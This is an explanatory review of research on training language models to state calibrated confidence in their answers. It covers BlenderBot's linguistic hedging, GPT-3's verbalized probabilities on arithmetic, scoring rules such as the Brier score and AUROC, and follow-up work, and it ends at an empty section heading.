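# Early experiments in training language models to state how likely they are to be right

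## Calibration and stated confidence before the 2022 experiments

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It normally answers the questions it is given, and its wrong answers tend to sound as fluent as its right ones. Between December 2020 and July 2022, three research groups published experiments aimed at this problem, each training a model to indicate how likely it was to be right.

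The earliest work came from Facebook AI Research, where Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) made the chatbot BlenderBot hedge answers it had probably got wrong. Their paper, *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, appeared as a preprint in December 2020 and in a journal in 2022. In May 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), from Oxford and OpenAI, reported in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence level after each of its answers to arithmetic questions. Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that they had trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. The Anthropic team named the other two papers as the closest to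 their own.

### Why the authors wanted it

Mielke and colleagues wrote of "transparency about ignorance". In their opening example, the chatbot BlenderBot is asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier. It picks feathers, on the grounds that they outweigh a kilogram of anything else, and somebody who doesn't know the answer could believe it. Mielke and colleagues took the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers should be truthful and applied it to what speakers convey about their own knowledge. They added that conveying this truthfully would still matter if factual accuracy became perfect, because some questions have no known answer and others depend on context that a chatbot cannot have.

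Honesty is a more demanding standard in the later papers. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it "can communicate everything it represents internally in natural language" and does not misrepresent it. They consider this important for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, because an honest model with a misinformed or malign internal state could report that state, and humans could act on the report. Kadavath and colleagues also aim to train honest systems, and treat a model's ability to recognize what it does and does not know as a prerequisite.

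Confidence is a convenient place to start on such a large goal, because researchers can compare a model's stated probabilities with how often its answers are right. Good calibration may not be evidence of honesty, though, because a model could in principle achieve it by copying a well-calibrated person.

### Scoring a stated probability

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probability of being right matches how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level.

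Real models scatter their confidence over many values, so researchers estimate the agreement from groups of answers. They sort the answers by stated confidence and cut them into K bins of equal size. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, meaning the share of answers that were correct. The average gap is the calibration error:

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |\text{accuracy}_i - \text{confidence}_i|$$

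Lin and colleagues report this quantity, for which lower values are better, as mean absolute deviation (MAD). Kadavath and colleagues report it as expected calibration error (ECE) and always use ten bins.

A model can have a low calibration error without helping its user decide which answers to trust. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets five right, and states 50% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence gives the user no reason to trust one answer over another. Suppose a second model also gets five of ten right, but states 80% confidence in five answers, of which four are correct, and 20% in the other five, of which one is correct. This model is also perfectly calibrated, and its user can tell which answers are more likely to be right.

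The Brier score separates the two. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{mean of } (p - y)^2$$

In the 80/20 case, the four correct answers at 80% contribute 0.04 each and the incorrect one contributes 0.64, for a total of 0.80. By symmetry, the five answers at 20% also total 0.80. The sum of 1.60 over ten questions gives a Brier score of 0.16. The model that always gives 50% is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25, so Kadavath and colleagues treat 0.25 as the chance level on two-way questions.

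A little algebra shows what the score rewards. If an answer's true chance of being correct is *q* and the model states *p*, the expected score is

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The first term penalizes misstating the chance and is zero only when *p* = *q*. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule and a candidate reward for training. The second term is the uncertainty that remains after an accurate statement. It is smallest when the chances are near 0 or 1, so a model can lower its score by separating answers that are likely to be right from those that are not. Lin and colleagues, who call the Brier score MSE, therefore point out that a perfectly calibrated model need not score zero. Calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, as the model that always gives 50% shows.

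AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the scores sort correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The 80/20 model has five correct and five incorrect answers, which form 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the same confidence in 8, and the lower confidence in 1, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.80. If the model gave every answer the same confidence, every pair would be tied and the AUROC would be 0.5, the value for guessing.

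AUROC does not detect overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the stated probabilities. If every 80% in the 80/20 model became 100% and every 20% became 90%, the ranking would stay the same, but the probabilities would be badly wrong.

| Confidence attached to ten answers, five of them correct | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on five (four correct), 20% on five (one correct) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
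| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% on five (four correct), 90% on five (one correct) | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.80 |

Brier scores can also mislead because they depend on how hard the questions are. A model that is right 5% of the time and assigns 5% to every answer scores 0.0475, far better than the useful 80/20 model, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Lin and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they tried models smaller than the full GPT-3. The small models were so bad at arithmetic that assigning 0% to every question would have been reasonably well calibrated. A Brier score therefore needs a comparison, ideally with a constant baseline on the same questions, which gives every question one fixed probability chosen on the training set.

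### Confidence in a wording and confidence in a claim

A language model produces probabilities even without being trained to state its confidence. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of that number, and Lin and colleagues' "answer logit" is a normalized version of this logarithm.

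The probability a language model assigns to an answer applies to its exact wording, not to the claim it makes. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking who was the first president of the United States, where "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct. A model might put 40% of its probability on the surname alone, 35% on the full name, 20% on longer sentences naming the same man and 5% on other people. The most likely single answer would then have a probability of 40%, although 95% of the probability supports the same claim. Lin and colleagues note that a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the sentence.

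The problem is worse for questions with several right answers. One question in the GPT-3 experiment asks for any prime number below 208. There are 46, so a model that could list them all without error, and chose evenly among them, would give each a probability of about 2%.

Adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases would solve the problem for short answers, but Lin and colleagues objected that a complex claim has a vast set of paraphrases with no clear boundary. Another solution is to remove the choice of wording. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a list of lettered options and read off the probability of each letter, so that each option was a single token. In that format, their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. However, this method requires someone to supply the options, which a person asking an open question cannot do.

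The remaining option is for the model to express its confidence in the text itself. A verbalized probability is a confidence level written as a number, such as "61%", or as a word standing for a range. Linguistic confidence is a looser notion, the degree of certainty that an answer's wording conveys, from "I'm not sure, but" to a flat assertion. Both concern the claim, however it is phrased, and readers can use them without technical training. They also work for systems whose output probabilities nobody can compute, such as models that use outside search tools.

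### Why imitation is not enough

A model writes "90%" as tokens, like the rest of its answer, so the number may have no relation to how often the model is right. Whether it does depends on the training that taught the model to write such numbers.

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting human text, which produces a kind of calibration. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models are known to have well-calibrated token probabilities on text like their training data. But these probabilities reflect how often people continue a passage in a given way, so where people commonly write something false, a well-calibrated model gives the falsehood a high probability.

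Expressions of doubt have the same weakness. Someone who writes "I'm fairly sure" is describing their own knowledge, and a model is good at different things. Lin and colleagues observe that GPT-3 beat most humans on a computer security quiz but was much worse than they are at questions like 2 × 3 × 7. If it copied human confidence, it would be underconfident about security and far too confident about multiplication. People also misjudge their own knowledge. Mielke and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people's confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions routinely exceeds their accuracy, and BlenderBot may have picked up the same habit because it learned to talk from conversations between people on the internet.

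All three groups used further training to supply what human text lacks. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers continue training a model that has already learned from general text, using a smaller set of examples that each pair an input with the desired output. This adjusts the model's weights to make the desired outputs more probable. Fine-tuning can easily teach a model to put a percentage after its answers, but for the percentage to be meaningful, the examples must contain information about that particular model's errors. Researchers therefore have to ask the model questions, grade its answers and turn the grades into training labels. The three experiments did this in different ways.

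### Earlier work

Research on calibration had mostly dealt with classifiers, networks that assign a probability to each of a fixed set of labels, so the paraphrase problem didn't arise. The usual reference is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) by Guo and colleagues. According to Mielke and colleagues' summary, it found that modern classification networks were poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match their rate of correct answers. Earlier networks had been well calibrated on two-way classification.

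Findings on language models were mixed. Desai and Durrett (2020) reported that the pretrained models BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated on tasks such as paraphrase detection when the test questions resembled the training ones. Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on a broad benchmark of school and professional subjects, and Lin and colleagues interpreted the results as showing that the calibration of its answer probabilities carried over fairly poorly. A difference between training and test questions is called distribution shift. It makes confidence hard to estimate by any method, and it is probably the normal condition in use, since users also ask questions unlike those in the training set.

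Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) addressed distribution shift by training a calibrator, a separate predictor that estimates whether another model's answer is correct, on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The question-answering model could then decline to answer when the calibrator predicted an error. Mielke and colleagues also used a calibrator, but they wanted the chatbot to keep answering, in words less likely to mislead.

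Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied answers that a model generates word by word and found that T5, a large text-generating model, gave poorly calibrated probabilities on question-answering tasks. They improved its calibration by fine-tuning the model and by adjusting the probabilities it produced. To address the paraphrase problem, they reworded each answer by translating it into another language and back, then added up the model's probabilities for all the wordings, which also improved calibration. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this improvement but object to the extra computation and point out that the method cannot help when a question has more right answers than anyone can list.

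The closest thing to a verbalized probability before 2022 came from outside the academic literature. In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen wrote prompts that had GPT-3 label its answers to trivia questions with confidence words, such as "remote" for an answer very unlikely to be right. He did this with instructions and a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing GPT-3's weights. Lin and colleagues cite this as showing that GPT-3 could express uncertainty in words on simple questions like the examples in the prompt. But they describe their own model as the first, to their knowledge, shown to express *calibrated* uncertainty about its answers in natural language.

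## BlenderBot trained to hedge answers it was likely to get wrong

BlenderBot was a family of chatbots that Facebook AI Research built for casual conversation. Its developers trained the models on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit, then fine-tuned them on dialogue tasks meant to make them pleasant to talk to. Mielke and colleagues used the version with 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, because people had rated it the most engaging, though other versions were more accurate. It answered 5.0% of a set of trivia questions correctly. Removing its minimum answer length and conversational fine-tuning raised this to 6.9%, and a larger model reached 8.5%.

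### How often BlenderBot was right when it sounded sure

The questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions, each with a list of acceptable answers. TriviaQA also supplies documents that contain the answers. Mielke and colleagues removed these documents, so BlenderBot could use only what it had learned in training.

Crowdworkers labelled the linguistic confidence of each reply as DK ("don't know") if BlenderBot admitted ignorance, LO if it expressed doubt, and HI if it answered confidently. Replies that ignored the question got a separate label. The crowdworkers also judged whether each reply was correct, and they accepted replies that added something false to the right answer. Asked for the home city of the White Stripes and Kid Rock, for example, BlenderBot put the White Stripes in Jacksonville, Florida, and Kid Rock in Detroit. This counted as correct because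 it included the right city, Detroit.

The labels for correctness were more reliable than the labels for confidence. On 2,000 validation questions, all three annotators agreed about correctness 94% of the time but about confidence only 44% of the time, though at least two agreed about confidence 98% of the time. DK and LO were especially hard to tell apart because BlenderBot's settings forced it to write at least 20 tokens, so it couldn't stop at "I don't know" and would add a guess or a loosely related fact. This ambiguity matters less for the main results, which compare HI with everything else.

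BlenderBot answered 4.8% of the test questions correctly. It gave confident answers to 29.45% of them, and about 14% of those answers were right.

Mielke and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict from short word sequences whether BlenderBot's answers were correct. They found that BlenderBot tended to do worse on questions beginning with "Who" or "Which" and better on those beginning with "What is the".

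### Predicting the error and rewriting the answer

Mielke and colleagues built a system to adjust how confidently BlenderBot answers, without trying to make it more knowledgeable. BlenderBot drafts an answer, a calibrator estimates the chance that the draft is right, and a modified copy of BlenderBot rewrites the draft with a suitable degree of confidence.

BlenderBot has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it processes. The calibrator, a small neural network, combines these hidden states across tokens and outputs a probability that the answer is correct.

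It learned from BlenderBot's answers to 50,000 TriviaQA questions. Human grading on that scale would have been expensive, so a program marked an answer correct if it contained any of the acceptable answers. In a comparison with human labels, 85% of the answers the program marked correct were correct, and it found 91% of all the correct answers.

Mielke and colleagues fine-tuned the rewriting model in two rounds, both using control tokens, which are markers in the input that determine the style of the output. For the first round, they took 25,000 TriviaQA questions and added a token to each that matched the confidence of BlenderBot's original answer. A classifier trained on 2,000 human-labelled answers had labelled that confidence. The model learned to produce the original answer from the question and the token, and so to associate the token HI with flat statements and LO with phrases such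 as "I'm not sure, but". Mielke and colleagues used only the correct answers in this round, which at an accuracy of about 5% would leave roughly 1,250 of the 25,000.

The resulting model could change its tone, but it often changed the answer too. With the HI token, it correctly answered only 56.81% of the questions that the original BlenderBot had answered correctly.

In the second round, the model therefore also received the original answer as input. Another control token, SAME or DIFF, indicated whether the new answer should keep the content of the original, and the target was the first-round model's answer. It is hard to tell automatically whether two free-form answers have the same content, so Mielke and colleagues used correctness as a substitute. They labelled a pair SAME if both answers were correct and DIFF if only one was. They discarded pairs in which both were wrong, because answers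 can be wrong in many different ways.

The finished system always uses SAME. When SAME was combined with HI, 88.46% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. The tone was also easy to control. Human annotators judged 96% of the answers produced with HI to be confident, and only about 1% of those produced with DK or LO.

Training with SAME was less effective at preserving wrong answers, since every SAME example paired two correct answers. In one example that Mielke and colleagues picked at random, the question was how many von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*. The film has seven. The original BlenderBot expressed uncertainty and gave a false fact about a novel instead. With the LO token, the rewriting model expressed uncertainty but added that there were eight children. With the HI token, it stated that there were eight, "including Sally Hemings, Sally Field, and Johnny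 Depp."

The system also needed a threshold for the calibrator's probability, above which it would answer confidently. Mielke and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.025 on 1,000 of the test questions, which they then excluded from the final results. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest share of correct answers among the confident ones, regardless of how many confident answers were left. This gave a cut-off of 0.375. The system used HI above it and LO below it, and never used DK.

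### What the hedging gained and what it cost

On the remaining 3,793 questions, the share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%. Overall accuracy went from 4.8% to 5.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

However, the new system rarely gave a confident answer. Mielke and colleagues published a table comparing the confidence of each original answer with that of its replacement. Adding up its rows and columns gives 1,062 confident answers before the change and 72 after it. The other counts below are these totals multiplied by the published percentages.

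| Answers to 3,793 questions | Original BlenderBot | With calibrator and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1,062 | 72 |
| Confident and correct | about 145 | 28 |
| Confident and wrong | about 917 | 44 |
| Correct but not confident | about 37 | about 165 |

Before the change, BlenderBot gave more than six confident wrong answers for each confident correct one. Afterwards, it gave about one and a half. The number of confident errors fell by 95%, but the number of confident correct answers also fell, by about 80%. Mielke and colleagues considered a large drop in confident answers a necessary side effect for a chatbot that is wrong 95% of the time.

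The counts also show that BlenderBot's original wording was a better guide to correctness than the 13.7% accuracy of its confident answers suggests. About 145 of its roughly 182 correct answers were confident. Its other answers were right only about 1.3% of the time, so a confident answer was about ten times as likely to be correct. After the change, confident answers were much more likely to be correct than before. Accuracy among the other answers also rose, to about 4.4%, so a hedge was a slightly weaker sign of error.

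AUROC, which measures how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, makes the loss clearer. If confident answers get one score and all others a lower one, the AUROC is about 0.77 for the original BlenderBot and 0.57 for the new system. These figures, calculated from the published percentages, somewhat overstate how well the original separated right answers from wrong ones, because many of its DK replies probably contained no answer that could have been right. They still show how much the choice of threshold mattered. The calibrator produced a probability for every answer, but the system reduced it to a choice between two tones, one of which it used less than 2% of the time.

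When Mielke and colleagues used the LO token for every question, without a calibrator, 0.7% of the answers were still confident, and 22.2% of those were correct, compared with 38.9% when they used the calibrator. So some of the improvement over 13.7% was possible just by making confident answers rare, although the 22.2% comes from only about 27 answers.

When the researchers used HI for every question, overall accuracy rose significantly, from 4.8% to 7.7%, probably because a model that has to answer confidently cannot avoid the question by saying it does not know. But only 7.9% of these confident answers were correct, so the model also gave thousands of confident wrong answers.

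### Judging a calibrator when almost every answer is wrong

The system depends on the calibrator, for which Mielke and colleagues report a low calibration error of 0.018, or less than two percentage points. But calibration error is a weak test when BlenderBot's accuracy is only about 5%, because a calibrator that gave every answer a 5% chance of being right would also be almost perfectly calibrated.

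The reported error is hard to interpret because they divided the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal intervals and compared the accuracy in each interval with its midpoint, rather than with the average prediction. Every prediction between 0 and 5% therefore counted as 2.5%. A constant guess of 4.8% would have an error of 0.023, although its true calibration error would be zero.

Log loss is more informative here. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened, averaged over all answers. If *p* is the predicted chance of being correct, a correct answer contributes −ln *p* and an incorrect one −ln(1 − *p*). Lower is better, and like the Brier score it is a proper scoring rule. A constant guess of 4.8%, when 4.8% of the answers are correct, has a log loss of

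$$-0.048\ln(0.048) - 0.952\ln(0.952) \approx 0.193$$

At an accuracy of 5.0%, the result would be 0.199. The calibrator's log loss was 0.165, about 14% to 17% lower. So the calibrator learned to distinguish between answers, but the improvement is much smaller than one might expect from an error of 0.018.

Mielke and colleagues also trained calibrators with less information to find out what the predictions depended on. The table compares their results with the constant guess, whose scores are calculated.

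| Information available to the calibrator | Log loss | Calibration error (from midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder states | 0.1650 | 0.0176 |
| Decoder states only | 0.1628 | 0.0145 |
| Encoder states only (the question) | 0.1802 | 0.0061 |
| Neither set of states | 0.1786 | 0.0113 |
| Separate BERT model | 0.1635 | 0.0156 |
| None: constant guess of 4.8% | 0.193 | 0.023 |

Mielke and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a separate language model, to predict correctness from the words alone, without access to BlenderBot's hidden states. It did as well as the full calibrator, so it is doubtful that the calibrator was using information that only BlenderBot had.

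They also concluded that the question alone was enough to predict correctness "almost as reliably" as the full calibrator could. The calibrator that used only the question had the lowest calibration error, which seems to support this. But it also had the highest log loss of the trained calibrators. It improved on the constant guess only about half as much as the full calibrator did, so the answer added information that the question lacked.

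The calibrator gave only 28 answers in the test set more than a 50% chance of being correct, and Mielke and colleagues list them all. Its average prediction for these answers was 61%, and 14 of them (50%) were right. With so few answers, the difference could be due to chance. The list includes easy successes, such as an answer that the pancreas produces insulin, and some obvious errors, such as one that placed Pearl Harbor in Pennsylvania.

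### Building the hedging into the model

Using a separate calibrator and control tokens lets a chatbot's operator turn the hedging up, down or off. For cases where nobody needs that flexibility, Mielke and colleagues suggested "baking in" the hedging so that the model would express the right level of confidence by itself. This could be done by retraining the model on suitable answers or by training it to avoid answers whose confidence did not match their correctness.

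Researchers applied this idea to larger models. One way to choose the hedges for the training examples is to ask the model how likely its own answers are to be true. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) did this with Google's Gemini 1.0 models in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*. They corrected the models' probabilities using a small set of graded questions (2,000 for TriviaQA) and converted each probability into a phrase. For example, a probability between 75% and 86% became "likely" or "very good chance". They then fine-tuned each model on its own answers with the phrases added, using between about 7,600 and 12,600 examples for TriviaQA.

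The fine-tuned models' use of the phrases was well calibrated on new questions from the same datasets, without a separate calibrator. Calibration was best when the phrase came after the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that a hedge influences the model's choice of answer only when it comes before the answer. They did not fine-tune on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the models' probabilities were too poorly calibrated there to provide useful hedges.

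Another option is to see how consistently the model answers. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to whole paragraphs, which can contain many claims of varying reliability. They had Meta's Llama 2 7B write several paragraphs for the same request. Another language model merged these into one paragraph and stated a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly.

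To measure calibration, Band and colleagues had a reader answer a trivia question using only the paragraph and state how likely each possible answer was. With a language model as the reader, a version of Llama fine-tuned on ordinary factual paragraphs had a calibration error of 0.388 on TriviaQA. The reader answered 61.2% of the questions correctly, so the error was almost exactly the share of wrong answers, as it would be if the reader took every claim as certain. Fine-tuning on the hedged paragraphs reduced the error to 0.166 at about the same accuracy. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model more when the reader gave the right answer a higher probability, reduced it to 0.108.

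With human readers, the calibration error was 0.163 after fine-tuning and 0.116 after reinforcement learning, so the result did not depend on the simulated reader. The stated confidences covered a wide range, so the low error did not come from making a constant guess. Calibration was worse on unfamiliar material such as biomedical questions, where the error was 0.625 for the ordinary version, 0.389 after fine-tuning and 0.342 after reinforcement learning.

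*LoGU* (2024), another project on long answers, used a second language model to split each answer into single claims and check them against sources such as Wikipedia. Based on these checks, the second model rewrote selected claims to express uncertainty, which produced the training examples.

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a model using a listener's reactions to its answers. They had Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, answer each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. A second model played the listener, deciding from the phrasing of each response whether to accept it, with the answer itself blanked out. Training favoured correct answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, and treated an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome.

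They tested both models on people, leaving out questions the participants already knew the answer to. The participants accepted 32 wrong answers and 31 correct ones from the original model, compared with 17 wrong and 30 correct from the trained one. BlenderBot's result was much worse, because it lost most of its confident correct answers along with the errors. Mistral had an easier task, though, since nearly half of its answers in the test were correct. The study was also small, with five participants and fewer than 80 answers from each model. In a larger automatic test, the trained model gave no answer to 25% of the questions, compared with 0.8% for the original.

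In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) aimed instead to make a model's hedges match how consistently it gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that names the same director in nine of ten attempts should sound nearly certain. This training requires no answers graded for correctness, but a model that consistently repeats a mistake will learn to state it confidently.

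Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, another trivia dataset, added hedges that reflected how well the answers agreed with each other, and fine-tuned the models on the results. Their measure of faithfulness is 1 when the wording matches the consistency of the answers perfectly and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. For OLMo2 13B, an open model, faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on new PopQA questions, while accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9%. Hedges within the sentence worked better than hedges at the end, which scored 0.73. Chaudhry and colleagues found the opposite, although they measured how well the hedges matched correctness.

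The fine-tuned OLMo2 had a problem similar to BlenderBot's. Because its answers to hard questions varied so much, it described more than half of them as "impossible" or "almost impossible". Such a hedge may be faithful, but "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" is a strange reply to someone asking who directed it.

More recent work has returned to estimating confidence separately from wording the answer. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, first used reinforcement learning to train models to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence. A second model then rewrote the text with suitable hedges. They separated the steps so that the style of hedging could change without retraining, a reason similar to Mielke and colleagues' argument for control tokens.

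Liu and colleagues compared this two-stage system with Eikema and colleagues' method of fine-tuning on hedged answers, using ten datasets and a revised measure of faithfulness. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.66 with fine-tuning and 0.82 with the two-stage system, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 and 0.83. Fine-tuning also reduced Qwen's accuracy from 55% to 38%, while its accuracy with the two-stage system was 57%. Larger models scored lower than the two-stage system even with prompts designed to elicit faithful hedging, with GPT-5 at 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70.

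*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also adjusts the wording after a model has answered, and acknowledges that the hedges can be only as good as the confidence estimates they are based on. The best estimates came from sampling several answers to each question, which takes a lot of computation.

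## GPT-3 trained to state its confidence on arithmetic

BlenderBot's hedging relied on a separate calibrator and expressed only two levels of confidence. Lin and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to answer a question and then state its own confidence on a finer scale, in a line such as "Confidence: 61%". They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, through OpenAI's API.

### The arithmetic questions

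The experiment used a purpose-built test suite, CalibratedMath, which has 21 tasks such as addition, rounding and finding remainders. A program generates the questions and their correct answers. Each task is divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits in the numbers and their format ("1000" or "1,000"). Addition has 24 sub-tasks, multiplication has 9, and adding three numbers has one. The published counts add up to 196 sub-tasks.

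Arithmetic suited the experiment because its difficulty for GPT-3 varied widely and predictably. Multiplication was harder than addition, and problems with more digits were harder, so a model that stated the same confidence for every question would score badly. GPT-3 also couldn't do well by copying how sure people sound about arithmetic, because its mistakes were different from theirs.

The tasks form three question sets:

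| Question set | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34? |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | What is the remainder when 515 is divided by 8? |
| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100? |

In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Add-subtract alone and tested it on Multiply-divide and Multi-answer. Multiply-divide questions have a single right answer, like the training questions, but involve different operations and are harder. Multi-answer questions have several right answers, often very many, and are much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy was 65% on Multi-answer and 21% on Add-subtract. A model that had only learned which confidence levels were common in training would therefore state far too little confidence on Multi-answer.

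### Turning GPT-3's mistakes into labels

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target for every example, but nobody knows the correct confidence for a single answer. Lin and colleagues could not estimate it by repeating the question, because they had GPT-3 choose the most probable token at every step, which gives the same answer each time. Instead, they estimated GPT-3's chance of being right from its accuracy on similar questions.

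For each Add-subtract sub-task, the researchers sampled 100 questions and recorded GPT-3's answers, with no worked examples in the prompt. They used the percentage it answered correctly as the target confidence for every question in that sub-task. This produced roughly 10,000 training examples, each consisting of a question, GPT-3's own answer and a target confidence.

In one example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly answers that 23 − 22 is 1. The target confidence is 91%, GPT-3's accuracy on that category of question. In another, GPT-3 wrongly answers that 6 + 5 + 7 is 17, and the target is 36%. All sums of three numbers belong to the same category, so an easier sum such as 2 + 3 + 7 would also have a target of 36%, even if GPT-3 added it correctly.

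The method's main defect, which Lin and colleagues admit, is that it bases each label on GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. For example, 10 × 10 = 100 could receive a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. Add-subtract contains no multiplication, but its questions with round numbers presumably also received labels that were too low. A model could also match every target by recognizing the type of question, without considering whether its own answer looked right.

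Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, later objected that such labels assume that the questions in a group are equivalent. This is a reasonable approximation for arithmetic, since questions with the same operation and number of digits are fairly alike. Trivia questions have no obvious counterpart to the number of digits by which to group them. To label each question separately, researchers can have the model answer it repeatedly with some randomness and count the correct answers, as Anthropic's team did with 30 answers per question.

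### Why right-or-wrong labels would not do

If Lin and colleagues had labeled each correct answer 100% and each incorrect one 0%, ordinary fine-tuning would have taught GPT-3 how often each label occurs. Suppose GPT-3 gets 70% of some type of question right and can't tell which ones. It would learn to give the token "100%" a probability of 0.7 and the token "0%" a probability of 0.3. Lin and colleagues had the model write its most probable token, so it would write "100%" every time. For a type with 30% accuracy, it would always write "0%". The model's actual accuracy would be reflected only in the token probabilities, which a reader doesn't see.

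Averaging over a sub-task avoids this, because "70%" is then the label. Lin and colleagues also tried reading the confidence directly from the token probabilities, which is possible for a researcher who has access to them. They fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on the same questions and answers, with "True" or "False" after each answer according to whether it was correct. The indirect logit is the probability that this model assigns to "True", which would settle at 0.7 in the example above. Since each label reflects the individual answer, a correct 10 × 10 counts as correct however badly GPT-3 does on similar questions. The drawback is that the model no longer states its confidence in the text.

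ConfTuner later showed that right-or-wrong outcomes can train a written percentage after all, if the loss, the quantity that training reduces, takes account of what the numbers mean. Ordinary fine-tuning treats "69%" and "0%" as equally wrong when the label is "70%". Li and colleagues instead looked at the probability $c_i$ that the model gives to writing each number $i$ from 0 to 100, and averaged the Brier penalties that those numbers would earn:

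$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} c_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the model gets 70% of questions right, the average loss is 0.30 for writing "100%", 0.70 for "0%" and 0.21 for "70%", so training pushes the model towards "70%".

They trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, calibration error on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.480 to 0.041, and the average across HotpotQA and four other datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B improved much less on HotpotQA, from 0.631 to 0.421.

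### Training, and when to stop

Lin and colleagues planned a single pass through the training set, or one epoch, to limit overfitting. But they stopped after about 2,700 examples, roughly a quarter of the way through.

The researchers stopped training early because the targets only approximated what they wanted GPT-3 to learn. In their example, a sub-task has two questions and GPT-3 answers one correctly, so the target for both is 50%. A model that stated 100% for the correct answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score, but training would penalize it on both questions for missing the 50% target. Too much training could therefore remove whatever ability GPT-3 had to distinguish between questions in the same sub-task.

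To detect this, they computed a Brier score comparing the model's stated confidence with the actual outcomes on the training questions. They stopped training when this score levelled off or got worse, which happened while the model was still getting closer to its targets. They did not use the test questions to decide when to stop. The same check could not help the indirect logit, because its labels were already the individual outcomes.

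Lin and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers before any fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model only had to state its confidence in each one. Any improvement in the scores therefore came from better confidence estimates, not better arithmetic. In one illustration, GPT-3 was asked for any number smaller than 621 and answered 518. The fine-tuned model gave this correct answer 45% confidence, for a penalty of (0.45 − 1)², or about 0.30.

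### Names in place of words

In a second version of the experiment, GPT-3 stated its confidence as one of five words, each standing for a range of 20 percentage points. Lin and colleagues scored each word as the midpoint of its range. For example, a sub-task with 36% accuracy fell in the 20–40% range, so its word counted as 30%.

The researchers first had GPT-3 state its confidence using the words "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". They then tried "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", which have no natural order, and these worked very slightly better. All the reported results for words use the names, although the paper's opening illustration shows GPT-3 writing "Medium".

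Using names makes the experiment a purer test of learning from labels, because GPT-3 could get no help from what "high" usually means. But a user who read "Confidence: sam" would need a key to interpret it, and we can't tell from the results whether GPT-3 could learn to use everyday words for confidence with their usual meanings.

### Scoring rules as rewards

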